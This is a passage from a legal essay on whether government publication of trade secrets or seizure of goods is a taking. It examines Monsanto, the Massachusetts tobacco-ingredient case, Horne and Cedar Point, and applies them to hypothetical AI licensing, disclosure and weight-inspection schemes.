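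Monsanto sued to block the new rules, and in 1983 a federal judge in Missouri ruled that they were unconstitutional and barred the EPA from applying them. He thought the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and that the public could learn all it needed from a pesticide's label and the fact that the EPA had registered it. The EPA, then headed by William Ruckelshaus, appealed.

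### Why a secret can be property

The EPA had conceded that Monsanto had some property rights in the data. Because the extent of that concession was unclear, Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, examined for himself whether the data was property. Missouri courts treated trade secrets as property, and Blackmun followed them. He added that trade secrets resemble other property in that an owner can transfer them or place them in a trust, and they pass to the trustee in the owner's bankruptcy.

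The Court had also protected other intangible property, such as valid contracts and liens (claims on property that secure a debt). Blackmun quoted its 1945 decision about General Motors' wartime building space, in which the Court defined property as the owner's rights over a thing, such as the right to possess or sell it, rather than the thing itself.

One obstacle to treating trade secrets as property was an opinion Holmes wrote in 1917, in a lawsuit over whether a man could reveal a company's alleged secrets while preparing his defence. "The property may be denied, but the confidence cannot be," Holmes wrote. He meant that the man had to keep quiet because he had accepted the information in confidence, whoever owned it. Blackmun answered that Holmes had not denied that secrets could be property, but had found the question irrelevant to that case. This is a fair reading of Holmes, but Blackmun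 took his own definition of a trade secret from the 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law whose drafters had rejected property as the basis for protecting secrets.

The EPA also argued that FIFRA overrode state property law, because a national scheme could not vary with each state's rules. Blackmun replied that if Congress could remove property rights simply by overriding the state law that created them, the Takings Clause would protect nothing.

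Blackmun wrote that the right to exclude others defines a trade secret, so an owner loses the property when the government publishes the data or allows rivals to use them. He called it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data in marketing or to register products abroad, because the property's value lay in the advantage it gave over competitors. Five years earlier, in the eagle-feather case, the Court had found no taking partly because the dealers kept other uses of their goods. The two decisions are consistent only if the right to exclude competitors is more important to owning a trade secret than the right to sell is to owning a feather.

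This focus on competitors also limits the claim. Blackmun explained in a footnote that if published data revealed a pesticide's harmful side effects and customers stopped buying it, the lost profits would not count as a taking of a trade secret. Profits would have fallen because consumers valued the product less, not because the company had lost an edge over rivals. A developer would therefore have no trade-secret claim for customers who left because published test results showed that its model gave dangerous medical advice. *Monsanto* also does not clearly cover an agency that runs a secret model for its own work without benefiting any rival. In that case, the developer would probably have to rely on the wartime seizure cases.

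### Three periods, three sets of expectations

Blackmun named the three *Penn Central* factors but decided the case on only one, Monsanto's reasonable investment-backed expectations. He considered that factor so strong for some of the data that it settled whether their use or disclosure would be a taking. Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data.

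Monsanto had no takings claim for data it submitted after September 30, 1978. The amended Act specified how long applicants would have exclusive use of their data, when rivals would have to offer payment for using it, and what the public could see. Monsanto submitted data anyway because it wanted registrations, so it could not reasonably complain when the EPA did what the Act allowed.

Data submitted before October 22, 1972 produced the same result. FIFRA then had no rule about safety data, but the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, punished federal employees who disclosed secrets without legal authority. Blackmun held that this was not a guarantee of confidentiality. The government had long regulated pesticides and the public worried about them, so a company should have foreseen that Congress might one day favour disclosure. He found even less basis for expecting officials not to rely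 on the data internally, since the Trade Secrets Act did not mention such use. He also cited evidence, including a 1972 statement by the industry's trade association, that officials had used one applicant's data to assess another's product.

Only data submitted in the middle period could give rise to a taking. During that period, Congress had expressly assured applicants that the EPA would not publish their trade secrets or use them for a rival without consent. A company that relied on that assurance reasonably expected the EPA to honor it, and applying the looser 1978 rules to the same data would defeat that expectation. In 1975 Congress had tried to extend the protection back to data submitted since January 1970, but Blackmun did not extend his ruling to that earlier data, because an assurance given in 1975 could not have shaped what Monsanto expected in 1971.

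Even for the middle period, the Court did not find a taking. Monsanto would have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as secret when it submitted them, and that the EPA's action broke the assurance then in force. It would also have to show that any arbitration award had failed to cover its loss. No arbitration had yet occurred, so a final ruling would have been premature.

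Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing only for herself in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984), agreed with most of this but not with the treatment of the oldest data. She thought that publishing the pre-1972 secrets would be a taking, because publication was then illegal, officials did not do it, and applicants did not expect it. She questioned why heavy regulation made secrecy unreasonable to expect before 1972 but not after, when Congress had just regulated the industry more heavily. The Trade Secrets Act also exposed officials to criminal punishment, while the 1972 assurance carried no penalty unless the official intended to defraud. She mocked the idea that a company with good lawyers could rely on a secrecy promise only if Congress had printed it near the pesticide rules.

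O'Connor was less certain about use of the data inside the EPA. The trial judge had found that officials used Monsanto's data for only two competitors' registrations before October 1972, and that Monsanto knew of neither in advance. She wanted the judge to make further findings on what Monsanto had expected.

Justice O'Connor had the better argument about publication. The majority did not explain why a specific assurance without a general penalty should create a stronger expectation than a general criminal ban. But the majority's rule is the law, so the wording of a statute matters greatly to anyone who gives the government a secret. An AI developer that submits confidential documents to a federal agency cannot safely rely on the Trade Secrets Act alone and needs an express promise of confidentiality.

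### Giving up secrecy for permission to sell

Monsanto also argued that the 1978 rules imposed an unconstitutional condition, because Congress was making the company surrender property in return for a registration. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government cannot always require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse to give.

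Blackmun rejected the argument by treating registration as an exchange. Monsanto did not dispute the government's power to regulate pesticide sales, and he thought such a challenge would have failed. If an applicant knows the terms and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, submitting data in return for the advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking". He pointed out that Monsanto had kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978. A company that valued secrecy more than American sales could choose to sell its pesticide only abroad.

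How voluntary such a choice is depends on what the company gives up by refusing. If Monsanto refused, it could not register the product or sell it anywhere in the United States. Blackmun's reasoning is therefore stronger if selling a dangerous product is something the government may permit on conditions than if it is something the company was already entitled to do. The Supreme Court narrowed the reasoning on roughly that basis in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins.

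Blackmun supported his conclusion with a decision about table syrup. The Corn Products Refining Company made a syrup called Mary Jane from 85 per cent corn syrup, 10 per cent molasses and 5 per cent sorghum. The can listed those ingredients but not their proportions. Kansas health officials ordered the company to print the percentages and threatened to prosecute anyone who sold the syrup without them. The company argued that, because its formula was secret and its ingredients harmless, the rule took its property without due process of law.

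The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919). Justice Mahlon Pitney thought it "too plain for argument" that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. A manufacturer's right to keep its compounds and processes secret was subject to the state's power to require an honest description of the product.

*Corn Products* supports Blackmun's result, but Pitney reasoned that the state could require the information because buyers needed it, not as part of an exchange. He did not ask whether the company had received a benefit or had known about the rule when it developed the recipe, and Kansas did not offer it a licence. His reasoning would give regulators more power than *Monsanto* does wherever a disclosure tells customers what they are buying. But it might give them less where the secret is a production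 method that tells customers little about the product.

Musser infers from the exchange reasoning that when AI developers must submit information to get a licence, lawmakers will be freer to publish it later if they have not promised secrecy. He notes that some scholars think the lack of a promise is enough to defeat a takings claim, while others consider the forced surrender of a secret an unconstitutional condition. Lawmakers also have a reason to promise secrecy, since a developer that expects publication may submit as little as the law allows.

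### Helping competitors, and paying later

The trial judge had found a taking for private use, because rivals gained most directly from the EPA's reliance on Monsanto's tests. Blackmun agreed that rivals gained most directly but held that a use can be public even if the public never uses the property. Congress believed that the scheme would save companies from repeating expensive research, bring products to market sooner and increase competition among companies that mixed active ingredients into finished pesticides. Monsanto argued that the law would make it harder for companies to enter the market. Blackmun told it to take that argument to Congress, because the Court asked only whether legislators could rationally have believed that the scheme would work.

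He was just as deferential about publication, reasoning that Congress could decide how much the public should know. He saw two benefits of publishing the data that the trial judge had missed. Outsiders could check the EPA's decisions, and people could judge the risks particular to the way they used a pesticide.

The trial judge should not have blocked the EPA, because Monsanto could sue for compensation under the Tucker Act after any taking. The company argued that Congress had ruled out such suits by providing that a data owner who refused arbitration would forfeit payment. Blackmun read the provision more narrowly, as requiring owners to try arbitration before suing for any shortfall. Arbitration covered only a rival's use of the data, so an owner whose secrets the EPA published could go straight to what was then called the Claims Court.

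The Court vacated the injunction and declined to rule on the arbitration procedure, since nobody had yet used it on Monsanto's data. Litigation over the procedure continued in another lower court, which was told to reconsider its own ruling in light of *Monsanto*. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that this court again declared a key provision of FIFRA unconstitutional. The Supreme Court then held in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), in an opinion by O'Connor, that Congress could use binding arbitration with only limited review by courts.

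### The dispute over information as property

American lawyers have never agreed on why the law protects trade secrets, a puzzle that Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, said courts and scholars had struggled with for over a century. The answer affects what the government owes a secret's owner. If a secret is property, its owner has rights against everyone, including a legislature. But if the law only enforces good faith between people who share confidences, an official who publishes a secret under a statute may not have broken any confidence.

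Richard Epstein, a leading academic defender of property rights, wants stronger protection than *Monsanto* gives. In *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets Under the Takings Clause*, Epstein (2004) argues that lawyers exaggerate the differences between intellectual and tangible property. He considers the usual distinction between physical and regulatory takings "intellectually indefensible", and says that judges also misapplied it in *Monsanto* and in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision about tobacco ingredients. Publication illustrates his criticism, because it harms the owner of a secret as much as the seizure of a field harms a farmer, yet courts consider expectations only for the owner of the secret.

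Amy Kapczynski of Yale Law School thinks the law already protects secrets too much. *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022) argues that courts once used trade secret law to enforce fair competition and commercial morality. In 1974, in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, the Supreme Court gave weight to a second purpose, encouraging invention. Business lawyers then led work on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, a model statute that forty-nine states have adopted in some form. Kapczynski accepts that the Act made some claims harder to prove, since owners had to show real secrecy and economic value. But it also covered far more kinds of information than older courts would protect.

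Her examples of what companies now call secret include technology companies' workforce diversity figures and the water and energy needs of a Google data centre in North Carolina. Courts once refused to protect harmful or fraudulent secrets, such as those behind quack medicines. A test based on private economic value makes that refusal harder to justify, because a harmful secret, such as an addictive ingredient, can be very valuable to the company that hides it.

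Under Kapczynski's proposed rule, which resembles Pitney's reasoning about syrup, lawmakers could require companies to disclose secrets as a condition of selling in a market whenever the information helps people understand a product or service. She would apply this to the algorithms that select posts on social media. Her history is strong evidence that courts once gave public disclosure priority over secrecy, but weaker evidence of what a court would do now. A judge who followed her would still have to deal with *Monsanto*, which Musser notes the Supreme Court continues to cite favourably. The Court has not heard another case on the taking of a trade secret since 1984.

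The disagreement does not neatly follow party lines. *The Constitutional Protection of Intellectual Property*, a defence of such protection from the conservative Heritage Foundation, acknowledges that some conservative thinkers have argued both sides.

*Monsanto* falls between the positions of Epstein and Kapczynski. Blackmun called the trade secret a form of property, as Epstein would, but he allowed a takings claim only where the government had promised confidentiality. A judge who thought that trade secret law merely enforces confidences might have reached much the same result.

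### A developer that submits secrets under three laws

Suppose Congress requires a federal licence to sell powerful AI models, and a developer applies three times, each time submitting a report on a different training method. When it files the first report, the statute has no rule on confidentiality. Before the second, Congress promises that the licensing agency will not publish anything an applicant marks as a trade secret, and the developer marks its second report as one. Before the third, Congress repeals the promise and authorises publication of all reports, including those already filed. The agency then publishes all three, and competitors copy the methods.

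Under *Monsanto*, the developer has no claim for the first report, because nobody promised to keep it secret and the risks of AI were already a public concern. O'Connor would probably have disagreed if the Trade Secrets Act had barred publication when the developer applied. The developer has no claim for the third report either, since it knew the terms and still chose to apply.

The developer does have a claim for the second report. If the method in it was worth $30 million while secret and nothing once competitors had it, the developer can seek that amount in the Court of Federal Claims. It cannot get an injunction to stop publication if Congress has left that remedy available. If the report also reveals a safety flaw and customers cancel contracts worth $20 million, the developer bears that loss itself. If it forgot to mark the report as a trade secret, it probably recovers nothing.

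## 2002: a court strikes down forced publication of tobacco ingredients

The government already held much of the disputed data when Monsanto sued, but tobacco companies in Massachusetts went to court before handing anything over, and in December 2002 they won. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, decided the case, *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*. It is probably the most useful precedent for a developer that wants to stop a state from publishing its secrets, but it is weakened because the three judges each gave different reasons.

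### A recipe for every brand

In 1996 Massachusetts passed the Disclosure Act, which the Los Angeles Times (1997) described as the first of its kind in the country. It required manufacturers to send the state's public health department an annual report on each brand of cigarettes, snuff or chewing tobacco they sold there, listing the additives in order of amount. The department would publish information from the reports if it found a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the state's attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. Manufacturers would get 60 days' notice, during which they could withdraw the brand, change its recipe or sue to delay publication.

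Most of the additives were ordinary food ingredients, such as sugars, cocoa and licorice, but the combination that gave each brand its taste was secret. The companies had spent millions of dollars developing their recipes, and some brands, such as Marlboro, were worth billions. Only a few people in each company knew a full recipe. Suppliers signed confidentiality agreements and shipped ingredients in packaging that disguised the contents. Rivals had identified the chemicals in each other's products but still could not recreate the recipes. The companies said that a ranked list of ingredients would make copying much easier, and the state did not dispute this.

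Massachusetts defended the law on health grounds, arguing that additives might be harmful when burned, alone or in combination, and that some might increase the nicotine smokers got from cigarettes advertised as low in nicotine. The federal government received only combined lists that did not identify brands, so officials could not study a particular brand or warn its smokers. A trial judge permanently blocked the law in 2000, but an appeals panel reversed that decision. Welcoming the reversal, Attorney General Tom Reilly said in Convenience Store News' *Courts Back Tobacco Disclosure Law* that very little was known about the health effects of additives. The reversal did not last, and the First Circuit reheard the case en banc, a procedure normally meant for all of a court's active judges, although only three took part.

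### Three judges, three sets of reasons

Judge Juan Torruella wrote the lead opinion and applied the *Penn Central* test. He first rejected the state's argument that companies have no property right in secrets the law requires them to submit. Massachusetts generally protected trade secrets, and he did not think it could avoid the Takings Clause by passing a law that withdrew that protection from one group of owners.

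Torruella distinguished *Monsanto* on the question of expectations. Monsanto had chosen to submit its data, so its expectations depended on what the government had promised at the time. The tobacco companies still had their secrets and could rely on the state's ordinary trade secret law. Massachusetts cited the Kansas syrup case, in which the Supreme Court said that buyers were entitled to "fair information". Torruella thought this might mean naming the harmful ingredients rather than publishing the whole recipe. He added that the syrup's label already listed its ingredients in order of amount, so the parties had never fully argued about a secret formula.

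The economic impact was potentially enormous, but Torruella thought these two factors might not be enough to establish a taking. He decided the case on the character of the government's action. Publication would leave the tobacco companies with no trade secret at all, whereas the dealers in the eagle-feather case had lost most of the value of their goods but still owned them. He compared this with *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because Congress had abolished the right to pass on small shares of tribal land at death, even though it was addressing a serious problem.

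Torruella then weighed the companies' loss against the benefit to health. The Act allowed publication whenever it "could" reduce a risk, and he wanted more than a possible benefit to justify destroying valuable secrets. He also saw milder alternatives. Texas collected ranked ingredient lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota required companies to report a few dangerous substances, including arsenic, lead and formaldehyde, and published that information. The companies complied with both laws, and Torruella saw no evidence that a similar scheme would fail in Massachusetts. He suspected that full lists would help smokers less, because they might miss a dangerous additive in the middle.

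Torruella denied that he was requiring the narrowest possible law, and said he might have reconsidered if the state had convinced him that its approach was the best way to protect health. A state that can prove it needs full publication would have a better case than Massachusetts did. Under his reasoning, an AI law that makes developers publish their training methods because this "could" make models safer would be vulnerable. A law that requires them to publish specific test results showing danger would be closer to Minnesota's and easier to defend.

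Judge Bruce Selya agreed that the companies should win but thought that Torruella had made the case too complicated. He read *Monsanto* to mean that disclosing a secret is a taking if its owner reasonably expected it to stay secret, and that the judge need not weigh health benefits. He found a regulatory taking on that ground alone, but also argued that courts should extend per se rules to trade secrets. He reasoned that land and secrets both derive their value from other people's desire for access and the owner's right to refuse it. Ten acres in Manhattan are worth more than ten acres in rural Maine because people will pay more to use them, and a secret recipe for Marlboros is worth more than one for prune juice for the same reason.

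Torruella objected that Selya's reading of *Monsanto* would threaten many existing disclosure laws. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, the EPA may release a chemical company's secrets when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health. Selya answered that a company submitting data under such a law has fair warning. But that answer does not cover a company that sues before submitting anything, as the tobacco companies did. Torruella also doubted that age alone could make a statute constitutional if an identical new one was not. His argument was stronger, although Selya was right that the *Monsanto* Court had found expectations decisive without weighing the public benefit of disclosure.

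Judge Kermit Lipez dissented because the companies had brought a facial challenge, which required them to show that the law was invalid in all its applications. He agreed with Torruella that publishing an entire recipe would almost certainly be a taking. But the department could publish only a few harmful ingredients, and he thought the benefit to health would then outweigh the companies' loss. If officials proposed to publish a full list, the affected company could sue then.

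Torruella feared that by then it would be too late, because under *Monsanto* a company that knowingly submits a secret on certain terms cannot complain about those terms later. Lipez replied that the regulations promised confidentiality until any timely lawsuit was over, and that it made little sense to say a company had consented to publication when the rules let it resist in court. His answer is strong where a confidentiality rule is that clear. A developer whose regulator offers nothing similar has more reason to sue before it submits anything.

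The judges thus voted two to one to strike down the law, but a different pair agreed on the method. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) pointed out that the lead opinion and the dissent both used the three-part test.

### Secrets as the price of permission

The companies could have kept their recipes secret by leaving the Massachusetts market. The state's best argument was therefore that it had offered them a choice, as the federal government had offered Monsanto. Torruella and Selya both held that this choice was an unconstitutional condition.

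The Supreme Court set limits on such conditions in cases about building permits. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), it said that a government may not make someone give up the right to compensation in return for a discretionary benefit that has little or no relationship to the property. The condition must address a problem that the building project would cause and be roughly proportional to it. If a new shop will bring more traffic, a town may be able to require the owner to give up a strip of land for a wider road, but it cannot demand a public garden behind the shop just because residents would enjoy one.

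The tobacco companies asked for the same proportionality test, but Torruella declined to apply it because the Supreme Court had used it only where owners had to give up land for a building permit. Instead he used the easier standard from *Monsanto*, which requires a rational link between the terms and a legitimate government interest. Massachusetts still lost, because he held that the government must also give the company something valuable in return.

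Monsanto had received exclusive use of some data and a right to payment for other data with its registrations. The tobacco companies would receive only permission to keep selling a product that was already legal. Torruella compared this with *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). In that case, the Supreme Court said that building on your own land is not a government benefit, so California could not demand a public path across a property in return for allowing construction. If it were a benefit, a state could prohibit any ordinary activity and then demand property in exchange for permission.

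Torruella's distinction has a thin basis in precedent. A footnote in *Nollan* explained *Monsanto* as a case about a "valuable Government benefit", but those words came from Monsanto's own brief. Registration was also largely permission to sell. The distinction is easier to apply to a developer that already sells a model lawfully without a licence. If a state then makes publishing the training method a condition of staying on the market, the developer is in much the same position as the tobacco companies. If the state first sets up a licensing system for dangerous models and gives licensees real advantages, such as protection from competitors who copy their safety research, the state's position is closer to the EPA's in *Monsanto*.

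### Disclosure to customers in confidence

Three years later the same court, the First Circuit, upheld a narrower disclosure law in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005). The case concerned pharmacy benefit managers, companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers and employers' health plans. A manager could keep part of a discount for itself, or take a manufacturer's fee for replacing a cheap drug with an expensive one, and the customer often had no way of knowing. In 2003 Maine required managers to disclose conflicts of interest and certain financial arrangements to their customers, but not to the public, and the customers had to keep the information confidential.

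The managers' trade association argued that the law took trade secrets. Chief Judge Michael Boudin and Judge Timothy Dyk, who wrote the court's opinion on this point, doubted that the information qualified as a trade secret but found no taking even if it did. Customers might use the information to go elsewhere, but the managers could still negotiate discounts with drug companies. The judges found that the managers had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so they did not weigh all three *Penn Central* factors.

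The judges relied partly on timing, because managers typically renegotiated their terms with manufacturers every year and more than two years had passed since Maine enacted the law. Old contracts had therefore expired, or the managers had renewed them knowing what they would have to reveal. The judges said that even for earlier contracts, companies in a heavily regulated industry should have expected to have to tell customers about possible abuses. They compared the law with the rules that make public corporations disclose financial information to investors.

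The timing argument could matter more for AI than it did for cigarettes, because AI developers regularly train new models, while tobacco companies had developed their recipes before Massachusetts passed its law. Under *Rowe*, a developer would have a weaker claim for a method it developed after a disclosure law took effect than for one it was already using. A duty to tell business customers in confidence about a model's known faults would be much easier to defend than a duty to publish the whole training process.

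Torruella also sat on this case and agreed with the result for a different reason. Some managers had already shared the information freely with clients or kept the contracts in unlocked cabinets in hallways. They had no secret to lose, so the law could not be a taking in every case and the facial challenge failed. He quoted Lipez's 2002 dissent in support. A court that follows the later opinion will probably require developers to challenge a particular disclosure rather than a whole statute. The Ninth Circuit took that approach in 2025 in *Stolfi*, a case about drug prices.

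### When a company can get an injunction

*Reilly* is weak authority for asking a court to block a taking. Musser cites it to show that courts may block a law that offers no payment, but Torruella explained in a footnote that he let the injunction stand because Massachusetts had not objected to it on appeal.

The Eighth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Williams* (2023) explains more fully when compensation is an inadequate remedy. Minnesota had ordered manufacturers to supply free insulin to eligible residents, with fines starting at $200,000 a month for those that refused. The state argued that the companies could seek compensation in its own courts. The court answered that they would have to keep suing as the state took more insulin, and that such suits could not compensate them for future takings. It therefore allowed the industry's claim for an injunction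 to proceed, without deciding whether the law was a taking. The legislature added ways to pay the manufacturers in 2024, according to the state's *Defendants' Memorandum Supporting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024).

Publishing a trade secret usually destroys its value all at once, so the owner could in principle recover that value in a single lawsuit. A developer would have a better argument for an injunction against a law that repeatedly made it provide something without payment, such as free use of its model for every eligible applicant.

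A state's immunity in federal court may not prevent that kind of suit. In the Tenth Circuit's *Teva Pharmaceuticals v. Weiser* (2025), a drug company challenged a Colorado law that made manufacturers replace certain medicines or reimburse pharmacies for them. Colorado argued that the company had to sue in state court. According to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit confirms Colorado can be sued over EpiPen pricing law* (2025), the judges unanimously let the federal case continue because the company wanted to stop future takings rather than collect money for past ones.

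### Whether publication is always a taking

No majority in *Reilly* adopted a per se rule for trade secrets or ruled one out. The companies had argued for one, saying that publication would remove all the value of their secrets, as a total ban on using land does, and end their right to exclude others, as a physical occupation does. Torruella was uneasy about applying the total-ban rule outside land cases. On the physical-occupation rule, he pointed out that the Supreme Court had never said that intellectual property cannot be physically taken, and he left the question open. He thought a per se rule should lead to the same result as careful balancing, but he admitted that it would stop judges from considering the public interest.

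*Rowe* does not settle the matter, because Boudin and Dyk stressed that Maine's law did not amount to a "full taking". Suppose a state has strong evidence that a secret training method makes a medical model recommend fatal doses, and that hospitals cannot correct the fault unless the method is public. Under the *Penn Central* test, a judge could find that preventing those deaths justifies the developer's loss, and the state might owe nothing. Under a per se rule, the state could still publish the method but would have to pay what the secret was worth.

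## 1992 to 2024: bans on goods and duties to give access

In 2002 Judge Selya urged courts to extend per se rules from land law to trade secrets. The Supreme Court had expanded those rules in 1992 in a case about a beach, and it later applied them to a raisin crop and to union organisers' visits to a strawberry nursery. Lower courts mostly refused to apply them when a state or the federal government banned a product. A developer therefore has a stronger claim when officials demand its property than when they ban its product.

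### A beach where nobody could build

David Lucas, a developer, bought two lots on a barrier island near Charleston in 1986 and planned to build family houses on them. In 1988 South Carolina banned building on land exposed to beach erosion. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he had paid $975,000 for the lots and that they immediately became virtually worthless. The state's highest court applied the harm-prevention defence and refused him compensation, because he had not disputed the legislature's finding that building there would damage the coast.

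The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion announced the total-wipeout rule, which treats a regulation as a taking if it leaves land without any beneficial use, whatever public interest the regulation serves. Scalia saw a heightened risk that laws keeping land in its natural state would have private property "pressed into some form of public service" while the government claimed only to be preventing harm. An empty beach, for example, benefits the public much as a park does. He also distrusted the harm-prevention defence because almost any law can be described as either preventing a harm or providing a benefit, so a legislature could always avoid paying compensation by choosing the first description.

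Under Scalia's one exception, the government owes nothing if background law, meaning the property and nuisance rules that already applied to the land, would have barred the use anyway. Nuisance is the judge-made rule against using property in ways that seriously harm neighbours or the public. Scalia's example was a nuclear power station found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government can order its removal without compensating the owner, even if the land has no other productive use, because the owner never had a right to run a reactor there. South Carolina's courts later found no such rule against building houses on Lucas's beachfront lots, and the state paid him for them.

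A government defending a ban on an AI model would want to compare the model to the reactor. The comparison is reasonable for a model that would predictably help strangers shut down a hospital's computers. But judges developed nuisance law for smoke, noise and polluted water, and have little experience applying it to software. The government would have more difficulty if experts disagreed about whether the model was dangerous.

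The total-wipeout rule also covers very few owners. Scalia accepted that an owner who loses 95 per cent of a property's value may get nothing under the *Penn Central* test, while one who loses all of it is paid in full.

He also gave a warning, citing the eagle-feather decision, that governments have quoted ever since. Because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, owners of personal property (anything other than land and buildings) should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. An AI developer could argue that the warning does not cover its model, because it can also use the model to write software, for example. But if the developer can still profit from using the model, a ban on selling it has not removed all beneficial use, so the total-wipeout claim fails.

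### Raisins and pesticides

The warning in *Lucas* left open whether owners of goods had less protection when the government took the goods themselves. The Supreme Court answered that question in a case involving Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California. Under a programme to stabilise the raisin market, a government committee decided each year how much of their crop growers had to set aside for the government without payment. The share was 47 per cent in 2002–2003 and 30 per cent the following year. The committee sold or gave away the reserve raisins and returned any profit to the growers. For the first of those years, growers received less than it had cost to produce the crop, and for the second they received nothing.

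The Hornes refused to set aside any raisins. The government sent trucks to their premises, and the Hornes turned them away. The government then fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine justices agreed that the raisin reserve requirement was a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home. He read *Lucas* as a case about regulation. Owners may have to expect new rules on using or selling their goods, he reasoned, but they still do not expect officials to take those goods away. In support, he quoted *James v. Campbell*, a nineteenth-century decision in which the Court had said that the government could not use a patented invention without just compensation. Patent owners who claim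 protection under the Takings Clause now cite that passage, although *Horne* did not involve patents.

The Hornes conceded that the government could have banned the sale of the same raisins without committing a per se taking. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who alone thought there had been no taking, found this baffling, because a grower might prefer a small share of the proceeds to a ban. Roberts acknowledged that a seizure and a production limit may cost a grower the same amount, but answered that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends".

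Sotomayor was right about the economics, but the distinction is now firmly part of the law, so a developer ordered to stop selling a model starts in a weaker position than one ordered to deliver it. *Horne* is still an imperfect precedent for the second developer. Roberts stressed that the growers lost every right in the reserve raisins, including possession and use, whereas a developer would keep its own copy of the weights.

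The government also relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the Hornes had chosen to enter the raisin market and could have grown something else or sold their grapes for wine. Roberts replied that the government may regulate the sale of produce but may not treat permission to sell it as a special benefit and demand property in return. He explained that *Monsanto* was about conditioning the sale of hazardous substances on the disclosure of information about their hazards, and wrote that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm for property owners, quotes this line in *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*.

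Both sides in an AI case can use this distinction. A government would compare a powerful model to a pesticide, because criminals might use the model to break into computer systems or design a weapon. A developer would answer that its customers mostly use the model to summarise documents and write code, and that companies have always been free to sell software without a licence.

Roberts described *Monsanto* as a case about a hazardous product and information on its hazards, and a regulator would do well to meet both conditions. The results of tests on whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus would meet them. A full list of the books used to train a model for writing short stories probably would not, and a court might decide that a developer required to disclose it was in the same position as the Hornes.

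Roberts also rejected the government's attempt to subtract from the Hornes' compensation the benefits that the raisin programme had supposedly brought them through higher prices. The Court kept to market value. A government that seized a model could therefore expect resistance if it deducted the value of a safer and more trusted AI market from the payment.

### Union organisers in the strawberry sheds

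Six years later the Court applied a per se rule to a right of access. A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Organisers arrived at Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower, at five one morning in October 2015 and called to workers through bullhorns. Cedar Point and another grower sued the state's labour board, arguing that the regulation had taken their right to keep people off their land.

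In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with the growers by six votes to three. Roberts wrote that the regulation appropriated the growers' right to exclude the organisers by giving them a right to enter, rather than just restricting how the growers used their land. This made it a physical taking, so the *Penn Central* test did not apply. It was a taking even though the organisers came for only part of the day and part of the year. Roberts saw no reason to treat a right of entry lasting 364 days differently from one lasting 365, and wrote that the length of the intrusion affects only how much the government owes.

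Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that California had regulated the growers' right to exclude others without appropriating it. He reasoned that neither the state nor the union had acquired a recognised interest in the land, and that the growers could still exclude everyone else. He calculated that organisers could be present only about 4 per cent of the time. Earlier decisions had treated permanent occupation as an automatic taking and applied a balancing test to temporary entry, and he would have kept that distinction.

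He also feared that the new rule would threaten ordinary inspections. Roberts answered with three limits. An isolated trespass by an official is an ordinary civil wrong, not a taking. Entry that background law already permitted takes nothing from the owner, so police may carry out a lawful search, and officials may enter land to prevent an imminent disaster. The government may also require access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration if the condition passes the connection-and-proportionality test from the building-permit cases.

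Roberts expected reasonable health and safety inspections to pass that test easily. His examples were inspections of pesticides, drugs, hydroelectric projects and nuclear materials, and he cited *Monsanto*. He thus applied the test more broadly than Torruella, who had limited it to building permits. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the justices agreed unanimously that the test covers permit conditions set by legislatures as well as those officials impose on a single applicant. *Sheetz* concerned a fee for building a house, so it may not apply beyond land, but a developer could still cite it against a condition in a federal AI licensing statute.

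### Could a regulator inspect the weights?

Suppose Congress requires a licence to sell the most powerful models, and lets inspectors visit a licensed developer's premises twice a year to examine the weights and run tests on them. A court would almost certainly treat this scheme like the drug and nuclear inspections. It resembles the California regulation in that inspectors have a legal right to enter a private building repeatedly. But the inspections are a condition of the licence and address the danger that justifies licensing, and two visits a year are a modest burden on a large company.

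The law is less clear if no licence exists and Congress simply authorises inspectors to enter any company that trains a large model. After *Horne*, the government could not easily argue that permission to sell software was the benefit given in exchange for access. Breyer warned that inspections of food products and preschools might be vulnerable, and an article on Lewis & Clark Law School's environmental law blog expresses doubt that the exception for government benefits covers every kind of inspection. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) says Breyer was right that many common environmental and health inspections may be at risk.

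These warnings seem somewhat overstated. Roberts distinguished the union organisers partly because their access had nothing to do with "any risk posed to the public", which suggests that an inspection addressing a real danger could survive a takings claim even without a licence. The government could also rely on its traditional power to carry out reasonable searches, especially if inspectors first obtained a warrant. Congress would still be safer making inspection part of a licence, because Roberts expressly approved that.

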